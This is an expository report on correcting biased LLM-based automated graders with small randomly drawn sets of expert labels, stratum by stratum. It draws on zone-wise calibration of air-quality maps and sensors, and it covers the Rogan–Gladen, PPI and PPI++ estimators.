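# Correcting automated graders with a small set of expert labels, stratum by stratum

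## What are the grader, the audit set and the affine correction?

An automated grader is a program that scores the output of an AI system in place of a person. Today it is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which receives a question, an answer and a scoring guide and returns a number or a verdict. Developers rely on graders because there are too few qualified people to judge every answer. A test of a medical assistant can produce ten thousand answers, but the available physicians may have time to read only a hundred.

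Expert judgements cost far more than automated ones. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, experts compared finished pieces of work side by side, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At an hour each, ten thousand judgements would take one expert about five working years. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had language models score school essays at list prices between 12 cents and $7.20 per thousand essays.

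The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). But a grader can come close to the experts on individual items and still get the average over ten thousand items wrong. The remedy is to keep the grader's scores for all the items, have experts label a few items, and use those labels to estimate the grader's errors.

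### Bias and noise

Z is the grader's score on an item, and Y is the expert label, a qualified person's judgement of the same item, which serves as the reference. The grader's error is Z − Y. The bias is the average error over all items. The noise is what remains of each item's error after subtracting the bias, and it can be positive or negative.

Suppose a grader works on a scale from 0 to 10, runs 0.8 points high on average, and has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the noise is independent across items, its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of items. It typically moves the average by 0.2 points over 100 items and by 0.02 over 10,000, but the bias is 0.8 points in both cases. So the larger evaluation produces a very precise average that is 0.8 points too high, and this error can't be detected from the grader's scores alone.

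Biases of this relative size occur in practice. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below. Yet all twelve correlated with the human scores about equally well, between .47 and .56, because a constant shift in scores doesn't change a correlation. On English essays that two trained people had also scored, the standard deviation in harshness was 8 to 15 times as large among the models as between the two people.

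Grading each essay more than once did not help much. Nine of the twelve models already gave reproducible scores from a single pass, and averaging repeated scores made them steadier but not as accurate as a second human rater's. Sunkavalli's explanation is that averaging makes a score more consistent without removing its bias.

Pooling several graders runs into the same limit when they share a bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about the standard defences, and Rangel and Davalos give an example. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Their best open-weight model reached 0.604, and taking the median score of the best three gave a slightly lower 0.594.

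High agreement doesn't rule out false findings either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated researchers who compare groups using raw grader scores when no true difference exists. On rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers commonly call almost perfect. This is probably because, when the noise is small, even a slight bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

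### The audit set

Measuring the bias takes items on which both numbers exist. The audit set is the small set of items that have a grader score and an expert label. With the two side by side, anyone can compute the grader's average error and subtract it from the average over the whole evaluation. After that step more grading does pay: as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, each further graded item reduces the variance of the corrected estimate and adds no new bias. (Prediction-powered inference is the name of one established family of such corrections.)

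The gain is limited, though, because the audit set is itself a small sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for graders that only pass or fail an answer. Even with an unlimited number of graded answers, some uncertainty remains, and it depends only on the answers that people have labelled. For example, if a grader passes 90% of the good answers and fails 70% of the bad ones, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points.

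Which items the experts label matters as much as how many. Suppose the grader that runs 0.8 points high overstates scores by 2 points on long answers, which make up a fifth of the evaluation, and by 0.5 points on the rest (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8). A random sample of 100 items will contain about 20 long answers, so the measured bias will be close to its true value. But if the staff pick items by hand and favour long answers, so that these make up half of the audit set, the measured bias will be 1.25 points and the corrected average will be 0.45 points too low. Labelling more items chosen this way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

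For this reason Arawjo calls random selection "not optional". The analyst has to draw the audit set from the items whose average they want to know, not from last year's test or the cases that users complained about. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, also requires random selection for corrections that rescale the scores as well as shift them, because an audit set with too many items from one end of the scale can tilt the fitted line. The chances of selection need not be equal, and *Metric Match* (2026) describes a line of work in which the analyst gives some items a higher chance, usually those that would reduce the uncertainty most, and then reweights them. This works when the analyst knows each item's chance of selection, which is not the case with hand-picked items.

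Arawjo adds that the people who build the grader must not use the audit items to adjust its prompt. This rule is easy to break without noticing, for example by looking at the disagreements and rewording an instruction. If they do this, the grader will perform better on those items than on others, and the error measured on the audit set will be too low.

### Intercept, slope and stratum

The simplest correction subtracts the average error from every score. An affine correction is slightly more general and maps each grader score Z to the expert scale along a straight line, a + bZ. The intercept a shifts all scores by the same amount, and the slope b spreads them out (if above 1) or draws them together (if below 1).

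The first example is a generous grader that gives every answer 1.5 points more than an expert would on the 0 to 10 scale. An answer worth 4 gets 5.5, and one worth 7 gets 8.5. The differences between scores are right and only the level is wrong, so the correction has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.5. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five graders were more lenient than human subject experts. But 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 models gave lower scores than humans did, as did 12 of the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested.

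A second grader compresses its scores into a narrow band. It gives 3.5, 5 and 6.5 to answers that an expert would score 0, 5 and 10. If the answers deserve 5 on average, the grader's scores also average 5, so its bias is zero and subtracting the bias changes nothing, even though nearly every score is wrong. A worse problem is that the grader understates improvements. If a better AI system's answers deserve 8 on average, the grader gives them an average of 5.9, so a 3-point improvement looks like 0.9. A correction with a slope of 3.33 and an intercept of −11.67 fixes this by mapping 3.5 back to 0, 5.9 to 8 and 6.5 to 10. Real scores also contain noise, which the correction amplifies, so the right slope is harder to choose than it is here.

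The pass/fail grader from Lee and colleagues' example also has a slope problem. It passes 60% of all answers when half are good and 84% when 90% are good, so a 40-point difference in the true rate becomes a 24-point difference in the pass rate. The two rates are equal only when 75% of the answers are good.

Rangel and Davalos found that every model they examined squeezed scores toward the middle of the scale. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, the top mark, and 2.15 to essays that humans scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 did this too, even though its average error was only −0.01.

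Part of this pattern can be an artifact of random error in the human scores. An essay may have received a 6 because its rater was generous, and a second score, from a person or a machine, will then tend to be lower. Sunkavalli checked for this by sorting essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the models with the other rater. The models clearly pulled scores toward the middle in two of four essay sets, but the effect was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth. It seems safer to measure the slope on one's own items than to assume that a language model always pulls scores toward the middle.

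None of this matters to someone who needs only a ranking, because a single straight line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the items. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates model scores by rank correlation alone for this reason, and notes that funders also use panel scores to rank proposals. The scale does have to be right if an evaluation is meant to show how good the answers are, or how much better they are than last month's.

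A single line may also not be enough for all items. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three documented biases of language models that compare two answers: position bias (favouring the answer in first or second place), verbosity bias (favouring the longer answer) and family bias (favouring the answer from a model in the grader's own family). *Play Favorites* (2025) measured family bias against human scores and found that it was almost unchanged after accounting for length. These biases differ between graders, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a fix for verbosity bias tuned to one provider's models may not work for another's.

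The length effect ran the other way in the essays Rangel and Davalos studied. On a scale of 1 to 6, the typical model scored the shortest fifth 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Shifting every score by the same amount could not correct both groups.

The natural response is to divide the items into non-overlapping parts, called strata, and fit a line in each. Stratum k holds a share w_k of all the items and n_k of the expert labels, and its correction has intercept a_k and slope b_k. In the example of the uneven grader, long answers would form one stratum with a share of 0.2 and an intercept of −2, and the other answers would form a second with a share of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.5. Both would have a slope of 1. The strata must be defined by something known for every item, such as its length, its topic or the system that produced it. They cannot be defined by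 the expert labels, because most items have none.

Air-quality networks correct cheap sensors this way, zone by zone. Applying the same practice to graders is a proposal, but the statistical methods it leads to are well established.

### Single scores and averages

A correction can repair individual scores, so that a particular student gets the mark an expert would have given. It can also estimate an average, such as the mean quality of ten thousand answers or the share that an expert would pass. The rest of this report is mainly about estimating averages, which is much easier than repairing individual scores.

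Morandi uses an example to distinguish accuracy on the average from accuracy on single items. A "corrector" that ignores the grader's score and gives every item the average of the expert labels gets the average right but is useless for any single item. His experiment shows a milder version of this difference. After he fitted a straight line to 100 labelled items, the error in the average fell from 0.71 points to 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 5. The typical error on a single item fell only from 0.74 to 0.36, and it was still 0.36 with 1,500 labelled items. The grader was artificial, built to have a bias that no straight line can remove completely, and the reference scores came from another model, GPT-4, so the figures illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence of how real graders behave.

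Sunkavalli's results, which come from real graders and human scores, are similar. When one version of a Claude model replaced the previous one as grader, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. Correcting against human-scored essays reduced that false decline to 0.1 points. Correction reduced the error on single essays much less. Averaged over the models, the root-mean-square error was 191 points without correction, 160 after a plain shift fitted on 100 essays, and 154 after a straight-line correction. The difference between the two corrections is too small to distinguish from chance. Some of the remaining error comes from errors in the human scores.

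An error of that size matters a great deal to a student near a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600, the harshest of the inexpensive models wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction it wrongly failed 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%. Mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, but each student affected still has the wrong result.

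## How do air-quality networks correct cheap measurements zone by zone?

Agencies that monitor air pollution trust their reference stations, but they have only a few because the stations are too expensive to put on every street. Thulliez and Coron (2025), in *Using low-cost sensors to improve NO2 concentration maps derived from physico-chemical models*, worked with four stations for the French city of Rouen. Agencies also get a large supply of cheaper data from micro-sensors and computer models. Micro-sensors are small devices that cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a station. The models use data on traffic, weather and the layout of the city to produce maps with a calculated concentration for every street.

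Micro-sensors and computed maps are both biased. Agencies usually correct micro-sensors one device at a time. The zone-by-zone method described below corrects the map, which is more like an automated grader than a micro-sensor is, because it supplies a value everywhere.

### Calibration beside a reference station

A micro-sensor responds to more than the pollutant it is meant to measure, and *Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors* (Hayward, Martin and colleagues, 2024) lists temperature, humidity and other gases among the causes of error. An electrochemical sensor, for example, cannot distinguish nitrogen dioxide from ozone. Two sensing parts from the same batch can also respond differently to the same air. Researchers can measure these effects precisely in a laboratory, but *Nitrogen Dioxide Monitoring by Means of a Low-Cost Autonomous Platform* (Koziel, Pietrenko-Dabrowska and colleagues, 2025)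 points out that laboratory conditions seldom occur outdoors, so most researchers calibrate in the field.

Field calibration starts with collocation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Air Sensor Collocation* defines this as operating a sensor side by side with a reference monitor. The user compares the two series of readings and then adjusts the sensor's raw data, for instance with a multiplier, an added constant or both. Using both gives the affine correction a + bZ.

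Barcelo-Ordinas, Ferrer-Cid and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Multi-Scale Calibration of Low-Cost Ozone Sensors in Wireless Sensor Networks*, describe the procedure for 140 ozone sensors in Spain and Italy. They placed most of the devices within two metres of a reference station for three or four weeks in May and June 2017. For each sensor they fitted a linear regression that predicts the station's ozone reading from the sensor's raw signal, the temperature and the humidity. Then they moved the devices to volunteers' houses nearby and applied the fitted coefficients to every new reading from July to September. Nobody could check those readings, since the houses had no reference instrument. (A line fitted in a few weeks can also stop holding when the season changes or someone moves the sensor.)

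In Gdansk, Koziel and colleagues found that the reference readings varied more than their cheap sensor's, so they kept the multiplier on the sensor's readings above 1. One would do the same for an automated grader whose scores cluster too close to the middle.

A single linear correction can sometimes work for a whole country. *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data* (Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements, 2021) compared 53 sensors of one popular model with reference monitors at 39 sites in 16 US states. The raw readings of fine particles were about 40% too high in most of the country. A linear correction removed much of this bias in most regions, and adding a humidity term made the remaining bias more similar across regions. The final correction reduced the root-mean-square error from 8 to 3 micrograms per cubic metre, at an average concentration of 9. A single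 correction probably worked because sensors of this model agree closely with one another and so share most of their error. Separate corrections for each zone are useful when the error differs between zones, but even then, correcting for a measured cause of the error, such as humidity, can sometimes replace them.

Iowa supplied 55% of Barkjohn and colleagues' paired readings, so they discarded many of these to keep the fitted line from mainly reflecting Iowa's air. An unbalanced audit set likewise skews a grader's correction toward the overrepresented strata.

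Networks can also correct sensors in groups, instead of fitting one correction line per device or one per country. FAIRMODE (2024), a European forum of air-quality modellers, describes a method that groups sensors by distance, land use and season, and estimates a local correction factor for the groups near a reference station.

### Three equations for a biased map

Auder, Coron and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing physico-chemical models in air quality monitoring*, correct the computed map with a separate linear function in each zone. The idea came partly from ecology, where researchers had used a small set of standardised bird counts to calibrate a much larger collection of sightings made without a protocol.

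The model behind the map assumes a constant altitude, which is a poor assumption for a city surrounded by hills, and it seems to perform differently in urban, suburban and rural areas. Auder and colleagues therefore divide the region into zones. Earlier research had found that the map's bias grows with the concentration, so they let the bias depend on concentration as well as zone.

Let P be the true concentration at some place and hour. The model has one equation for each source of data (the letters are simplified here):

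Reference station: R = P + noise

Micro-sensor j: S_j = u_j + v_j P + noise

Map in zone k: M = P + (C_k + ρ_k P)

In this model, the noise averages zero, so the stations are right on average. The expression in brackets is the map's bias. C_k is the bias where there is no pollution, and ρ_k is how much the bias changes per unit of concentration. C_k and ρ_k are the same everywhere in a zone, but each micro-sensor has its own intercept u_j and slope v_j.

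The true concentration is unknown at most places, but the map's value is available everywhere. Solving the map's equation for P gives

P = (M − C_k) / (1 + ρ_k)

and putting this into the station's equation gives

R = a_k + b_k M + noise, with a_k = −C_k / (1 + ρ_k) and b_k = 1 / (1 + ρ_k).

So the analyst only has to fit a straight line that predicts the station's readings from the map's values at the same place and time. This is usually done by least squares, which means choosing the a_k and b_k that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The analyst then replaces every map value M in the zone, including those far from the station, with a_k + b_k M.

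For example, in a zone where C_k is 5 and ρ_k is −0.3, the map shows 12 where the true concentration is 10, and 47 where it is 60, so it is slightly too high in clean air and much too low in dirty air. The corrected slope is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the intercept is −5/0.7, or about −7.14. Applying this correction turns 12 back into 10 and 47 back into 60.

The map's equation has no noise term, so two places in a zone with the same true concentration always get the same value on the map. This makes the equation easy to invert. But an automated grader often gives different scores to answers that deserve the same mark. Inverting a line that predicts the score from the expert label therefore gives a different correction from predicting the label directly from the score.

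### Why every zone needs a reference station

The same substitution in the micro-sensor's equation gives

S_j = (u_j + v_j a_k) + v_j b_k M + noise.

This is again a straight line in M, and fitting it yields an intercept and a slope. But those two numbers depend on four unknowns: the sensor's u_j and v_j and the zone's a_k and b_k. If a micro-sensor's readings match the map perfectly, both may be correct, or both may show 5 + 0.7P, as in the example above, and be wrong in the same way. More readings of the same kind cannot distinguish these two cases.

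Auder and colleagues therefore require at least one reference station in every zone and exclude any micro-sensor outside such a zone. For graders, the equivalent rule is that every stratum with its own free line needs expert labels, and agreement between two graders cannot replace them.

### What uncalibrated micro-sensors add

In this model, micro-sensors do not improve the map's correction in a zone that has a station, even though they supply many more readings. Auder and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from the regression they print.

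They combine all the readings in a zone into one regression. Its design matrix has a row for each reading and a column for each unknown coefficient. A row for a reference station has the map's value in the first column, −1 in the second, and zeros everywhere else. A row for micro-sensor j has zeros in the first two columns, the map's value in the column for that sensor's slope, and 1 in the column for its intercept. So no column has nonzero entries for both a station and a micro-sensor.

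Because of these zeros, the quantity that least squares minimises splits into separate sums:

The total squared error is Σ (R − a_k − b_k M)² over the station readings plus, for each sensor j, Σ (S_j − c_j − d_j M)² over its own readings.

Here c_j stands for u_j + v_j a_k, and d_j for v_j b_k. For any a_k and any nonzero b_k, u_j and v_j can be chosen to produce any c_j and d_j. The micro-sensor sums therefore put no constraint on a_k and b_k, and the best values of these two are the ones the station readings give alone. Ten more sensors add thousands of readings, but they also add twenty unknowns, which can be adjusted to fit those readings equally well whatever the map's bias is.

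The micro-sensors can change only the noise estimate, because the combined regression assumes that all instruments in a zone have the same noise level. This affects the stated uncertainty of the correction but not the correction itself.

### The test in Grenoble

Auder and colleagues tried the method on hourly nitrogen dioxide data from the area around Grenoble, in the French Alps, with 9 reference stations and 12 micro-sensors. They fitted the lines on January 2017 and tested them on February. Their starting map was the average of two existing maps, a detailed one that showed only the yearly mean and a coarse one that changed every hour.

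They drew each zone around a single device, so that it contains the places closer to that device than to any other. They acknowledge that this division can link micro-sensors with stations very far away, and that pollution varies a great deal within a zone. They also fitted a separate line for each hour of the day, which makes 216 lines if all nine stations define zones. With data starting on 5 January, each line for a station rested on at most 27 readings.

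Some of these fits were unstable. The coefficients for one micro-sensor jumped from hour to hour without a clear pattern. Its intercept peaked sharply at 1 am, which Auder and colleagues attribute to the map's values being nearly constant at that hour. A slope is hard to estimate when the predictor hardly changes. The same problem would arise in a stratum where a grader gives almost every answer a 7.

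The study compared three versions of the correction. The first used only the reference stations. The second pooled the stations and micro-sensors in the combined regression described above. The third used the stations to correct the micro-sensors, then treated the corrected devices as additional reference stations, each with its own zone.

Six reference stations were left out, one at a time, to test the versions at places without a station. Each station's February readings were predicted with the line from a nearby device at the same type of site, such as traffic or urban. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in micrograms per cubic metre.

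| Station left out | Reference stations only | All instruments pooled | Micro-sensors treated as references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenoble Boulevards | 17.3 | 17.8 | 44.7 |
| Grenoble Rocade | 18.8 | 20.0 | 38.7 |
| Grenoble Caserne | 20.4 | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Fontaine les Balmes | 15.1 | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Grenoble Frênes | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| Saint-Martin d'Hères | 18.7 | 19.7 | 19.3 |

The version with only reference stations had the lowest error at five of the six. The pooled version's errors were 0.5 to 1.7 higher at all six, and Auder and colleagues describe the two sets of corrected maps as similar. This roughly fits the derivation, which implies identical lines. The small gap probably arises because the test gives the missing station the line of the nearest device. That device is always another reference station in the version without micro-sensors, but it can be a micro-sensor in the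 pooled version.

Treating corrected micro-sensors as references did far worse at Grenoble Boulevards, with an error of 44.7 against 17.3, because of a single hour. At 11 am the nearest micro-sensor's readings behaved like pure noise, the fitted slope was almost zero, and the error reached 150. Converting a reading into a concentration requires dividing by the slope, so a slope near zero greatly magnifies the noise, which is probably what happened here. At another location, this version gave negative average concentrations for 6 and 7 am.

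The table doesn't show whether any version is more accurate than the uncorrected map. Auder and colleagues plot that comparison by hour for two stations, Boulevards and Caserne. The corrections reduced the error by about 10 micrograms per cubic metre between 10 am and 3 pm but did not reduce it at other times.

This is a harsh test, according to the paper, because leaving out one station in six removes much of the reliable data. It also measures how well a line works at a station whose data were not used to fit it. Correcting a grader is easier if every stratum contains expert labels, because each correction then applies to other items from the same stratum. The closest comparison in Grenoble is the plain February test, in which each station's line had been fitted partly to its own January readings. In that test, the corrected map was generally better than the original at the same two stations,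 though less clearly toward the end of the day.

One winter month of data from a handful of stations is too little to show how well the method works in general. The results are also hard to compare with those from other cities because the field lacks common performance measures and validation methods, a major limitation according to *Evolving trends in application of low-cost air quality sensor networks*, a 2025 review.

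### How extra sensors can help after all

Thulliez and Coron, who had both worked on the Grenoble study, later changed the model so that micro-sensors could contribute. In Rouen they replaced the separate zones with a bias that varies smoothly with nearby roads, green space, elevation, temperature and a measure of wind. The coefficients for these are the same for the whole city, so readings from different places all help estimate them. They also used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. Because the ten micro-sensors were of one make, the model used the same prior assumptions for every sensor's slope and intercept. This limited how far a sensor's own coefficients could absorb the map's error.

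Thulliez and Coron fitted the model to data from the busiest weekday hours of December 2022, again leaving out one station at a time. The root-mean-square error was 18.6 for the original map, 17.2 after a correction based on stations alone, and 16.3 when the micro-sensors were included. They attribute the gain to the shortage of stations, since with one left out, only three remained to estimate the effects of roads, green space and elevation. At stations used in the fit, the correction reduced the error on unseen hours from 19.6 to 15.1 with or without the micro-sensors.

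So extra instruments of unknown scale can be useful if something else determines their scale. In Rouen, the benefit appeared at places without a reference station, but it was modest and was measured at four stations in one month. Some individual values still had large errors. At one station on 15 December at 5 pm, the measured concentration was 107, while the map showed 29 before correction and 36 after.

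### From zones to strata

No study appears to have applied the zone-wise map correction to automated graders. The proposed correspondence is as follows.

| Air-quality monitoring | Evaluation with a grader |
|---|---|
| Computed map, with a value for every place and hour | Grader, with a score Z for every item |
| Reference station | Expert |
| Micro-sensor with its own slope and intercept | Cheaper annotator or second grader |
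| Zone | Stratum |
| Line fitted to the station readings in a zone | Affine correction a_k + b_k Z |

The map is the grader's counterpart because it covers the whole area, is easy to consult once it exists, and has the bias that the zones describe in the equations of Auder and colleagues. Micro-sensors cover only a few places. They are a good counterpart in ordinary collocation because, like the grader, they are cheap instruments that someone calibrates against a better one.

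The result about uncalibrated micro-sensors also applies to second graders. If an evaluation team adds a second language model, or a group of inexpensive annotators, to score only items that no expert has labelled, the new scores do not improve the estimate of the first grader's line when the new graders' slope and intercept are unknown and unrestricted. The team can avoid this by having the new graders score the audit items too, which is easier than moving a micro-sensor to a station. The team can then compare the new scores directly with the expert labels, and the new scores may help predict those labels where the first grader's scores are noisy.

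The correspondence is weaker between a reference station and an expert. A station takes a reading every hour, which made up to 648 readings in the January data from Grenoble. An expert label is one judgement of one item, and a stratum may have only twenty of them. A line fitted to twenty labels is much less certain than one fitted to several hundred equally noisy readings. (By fitting each hour of the day separately, Auder and colleagues gave up most of this advantage.)

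All of a station's readings come from the same spot. They show how the map's error changes with the concentration there, but not whether the error is the same two streets away. If a zone has only one station, the agency cannot use the station data to check the assumption that one line holds throughout the zone, and it cannot keep moving the station to random addresses. An evaluation team, by contrast, can choose its audit items at random from the whole stratum. Twenty labels chosen this way give a rough estimate of the grader's average error, but it applies to the entire stratum.

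## What does an affine correction estimate when the instrument is a grader?

With a noisy grader, unlike with the Grenoble map, inverting the equation for the score gives a different line from predicting the expert label from the score. The two lines can differ greatly even within a single stratum.

### Inverting the score or predicting the label

The instrument model describes how a score arises from the true quality of an item:

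Z = α + βY + noise

The noise averages zero at every value of Y. An analyst who knows α and β can solve the model for Y, ignoring the noise. The corrected score is then (Z − α) / β, an affine correction with slope 1/β.

The regression correction needs no instrument model. The analyst takes the audited items and fits, by least squares, the line a + bZ that best predicts the expert label from the score. In a large audit set its slope is the covariance of Y and Z, which measures how strongly they vary together, divided by the variance of Z:

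b = Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Z) = β Var(Y) / (β² Var(Y) + Var(noise))

The correction's slope, b, comes from regressing expert labels on grader scores. If β is the slope of scores on labels, then b = r²/β, where r is the correlation between scores and labels. Without noise, b equals 1/β. Noise in the scores increases their variance, which is the denominator of b, and so flattens the line.

The grader that compresses its scores gives 3.5, 5 and 6.5 on average to answers worth 0, 5 and 10, so its β is 0.3 and the inverted slope is 3.33. If its scores also have noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the expert labels average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, then r² is 0.36 and the regression slope is only 1.2. A score of 6.5 becomes 10 under inversion and 6.8 under regression.

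Answers worth 10 score 6.5 on average, but answers that score 6.5 are worth only 6.8 on average, if the relation is a straight line. Both averages hold because answers worth 10 are rare and the grader gave many of the 6.5s to ordinary answers that it happened to overrate.

How rare excellent answers are depends on the audited items, not on the grader. If the labels had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2.5, the regression slope for the same grader would rise from 1.2 to about 2.0, but the inverted slope would stay at 3.33.

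The choice of line matters less for averages, as long as the audit set comes from the same population as the other items. Both lines pass through the point where score and label are average, here 5 and 5, so both return the right average apart from sampling error. Their estimates can differ when the population changes. If a better system's answers deserve 8 on average but score 5.9, inversion returns the correct 8, while the old regression line gives 6.1.

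### Pass/fail verdicts

For a grader that only passes or fails an answer, let Z be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let Y be 1 for an answer that an expert would pass and 0 otherwise. The average of Y is the true pass rate θ. The grader passes a share q1 of the good answers (its sensitivity) and fails a share q0 of the bad ones (its specificity). Its expected pass rate is therefore

E[Z] = q1 θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (1 − q0) + Jθ, with J = q0 + q1 − 1.

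Statisticians call this slope Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate.

The straight line in the instrument model is exact for averages here, because Y has only two values and a straight line can always pass through two points. This holds even if some good answers are easier to recognise than others, since q1 is the average over all the good answers in the stratum. If Y had more than two values, the straight line would be an assumption that could be false.

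The regression line is also exact, for the same reason. It connects the share of good answers among those the grader failed to the share among those it passed. Bayes' rule gives θq1 / E[Z] for the passed answers and θ(1 − q1) / (1 − E[Z]) for the failed ones. Both depend on θ, so the same grader has a different line in populations with different θ. The table shows this for a grader with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7.

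| True pass rate θ | Grader's pass rate | Good among passed | Good among failed | Regression slope b | Inverted slope 1/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 56% | 6% | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 82% | 18% | 0.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 96% | 56% | 0.40 | 1.67 |

When 90% of the answers are good, even an answer that the grader fails is more likely to be good than bad. A line fitted to a set in which 60% of the answers are good would put the chance that a failed answer is good at 18%.

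### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for the expected pass rate gives

θ = (E[Z] + q0 − 1) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders. They use the observed pass rate for E[Z]. From the audit set, they estimate q1 as the share of expert-passed items that the grader also passed, and q0 as the share of expert-failed items that it also failed. With q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 0.66, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60.

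All three inputs contain sampling error. If p is the pass rate over N graded items, and the audit set has n1 good and n0 bad answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/n1 ] / J².

Only the first term shrinks as the grader scores more items. Dividing by J² makes the estimate much less precise when the grader is weak, since a J of 0.2 multiplies the standard error by five. The estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1, so Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at those limits. They also add one success and one failure to each estimated error rate, which makes the intervals more reliable in small samples. In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 audited items, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values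 of θ.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a language model that judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. When at least one of the two reviewers was human, the raw rate of matches was about 5 to 8%. The formula lowers 5% to 2.1% and 8% to 5.7%, because the model wrongly matches 3.2% of the pairs that differ. For two AI reviewers, the raw rate was around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than one percentage point because false matches and missed matches nearly cancel at that rate.

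The low rates are the most sensitive to error in the specificity estimate. If the true specificity were 95% instead of 96.8%, a raw rate of 5% would mean there were no real matches.

Lee and colleagues extend the method to more than two categories by replacing q1 and q0 with a table of how often the grader gives each verdict to items in each true category. They simulated 1,000 papers with six recommendation levels and a grader biased toward the middle ones. The grader gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when the right number was 250, and the correction, using 200 labelled papers, reduced this to 265. But the standard error over ten repetitions was 12 papers after correction, compared with 2 before. Every category also needs enough labelled examples, so Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

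### PPI and PPI++

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do not estimate error rates at all. Their estimator, PPI, is the plain shift by the grader's average error on the audit set:

PPI = score mean over the unlabelled items − audit mean of (Z − Y)

Survey statisticians have long known the PPI estimator as the difference estimator. It is unbiased whatever the relation between scores and labels, as long as the audit set is a random sample and the scores do not depend on the audit labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. With n expert labels, the estimator's variance is Var(Z)/N + Var(Z − Y)/n. When N is large, PPI is therefore more precise than the average of the expert labels alone if the grader's errors vary less than the labels do.

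If the errors vary more, PPI is worse than ignoring the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes poor predictions as merely failing to improve efficiency, but that holds only if the analyst can give them less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add such a weight, λ:

PPI++ = audit mean of Y + λ × (score mean over the unlabelled items − score mean over the audit set)

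A λ of 0 gives the experts' average alone, and a λ of 1 gives PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the two score means have the same expected value. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(Y, Z) / [(1 + n/N) Var(Z)].

In large samples, PPI++ with this weight is never less precise than the expert labels alone. Angelopoulos and his co-authors tested the method on simulated data with three levels of noise. In the middle case, where the noise varied as much as the outcome, PPI and the expert labels alone are about equally precise, while a weight of about one half cuts the variance nearly in half.

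The weight matters most when scores and labels are on different scales. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how often people preferred a model's answers, using public scores from several automatic evaluators and 100 human labels. With raw scores, PPI had a mean squared error of 0.495, or a typical error of about 0.70 on a rate between 0 and 1. The human labels alone had a typical error of 0.038. Some of the evaluators' scores were not on a scale from 0 to 1. A fitted line corrected this and reduced the typical error to 0.037, so almost all of the improvement came from removing error that the raw scores had introduced.

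### Averaging a fitted line

An analyst can also use the regression correction in the most direct way, by fitting a + bZ to the audit set and averaging the corrected scores over all items. A least-squares line always passes through the audit means, so its intercept is

a = audit mean of Y − b × (score mean over the audit set).

Putting this into the average of a + bZ over all items gives

audit mean of Y + b × (score mean over all items − score mean over the audit set).

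The fitted-line estimate has the same form as PPI++. Both start from the experts' average and adjust it for the grader having, by chance, scored the audited items higher or lower than the rest. The only apparent difference is the factor 1 + n/N, which exactly offsets a difference in the comparison group. PPI++ compares the audited items with the unlabelled items, while the fitted line compares them with all items, including the audited ones.

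The two methods still differ slightly because they estimate the variance of the scores from different items. Least squares uses only the audit set, while PPI++ also uses the unlabelled items. Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that the resulting estimates agree to first order. The gap between the estimates is proportional to the difference between the two fitted slopes times the chance difference between the two score means. Both factors shrink as the audit set grows, so their product shrinks faster than the standard error.

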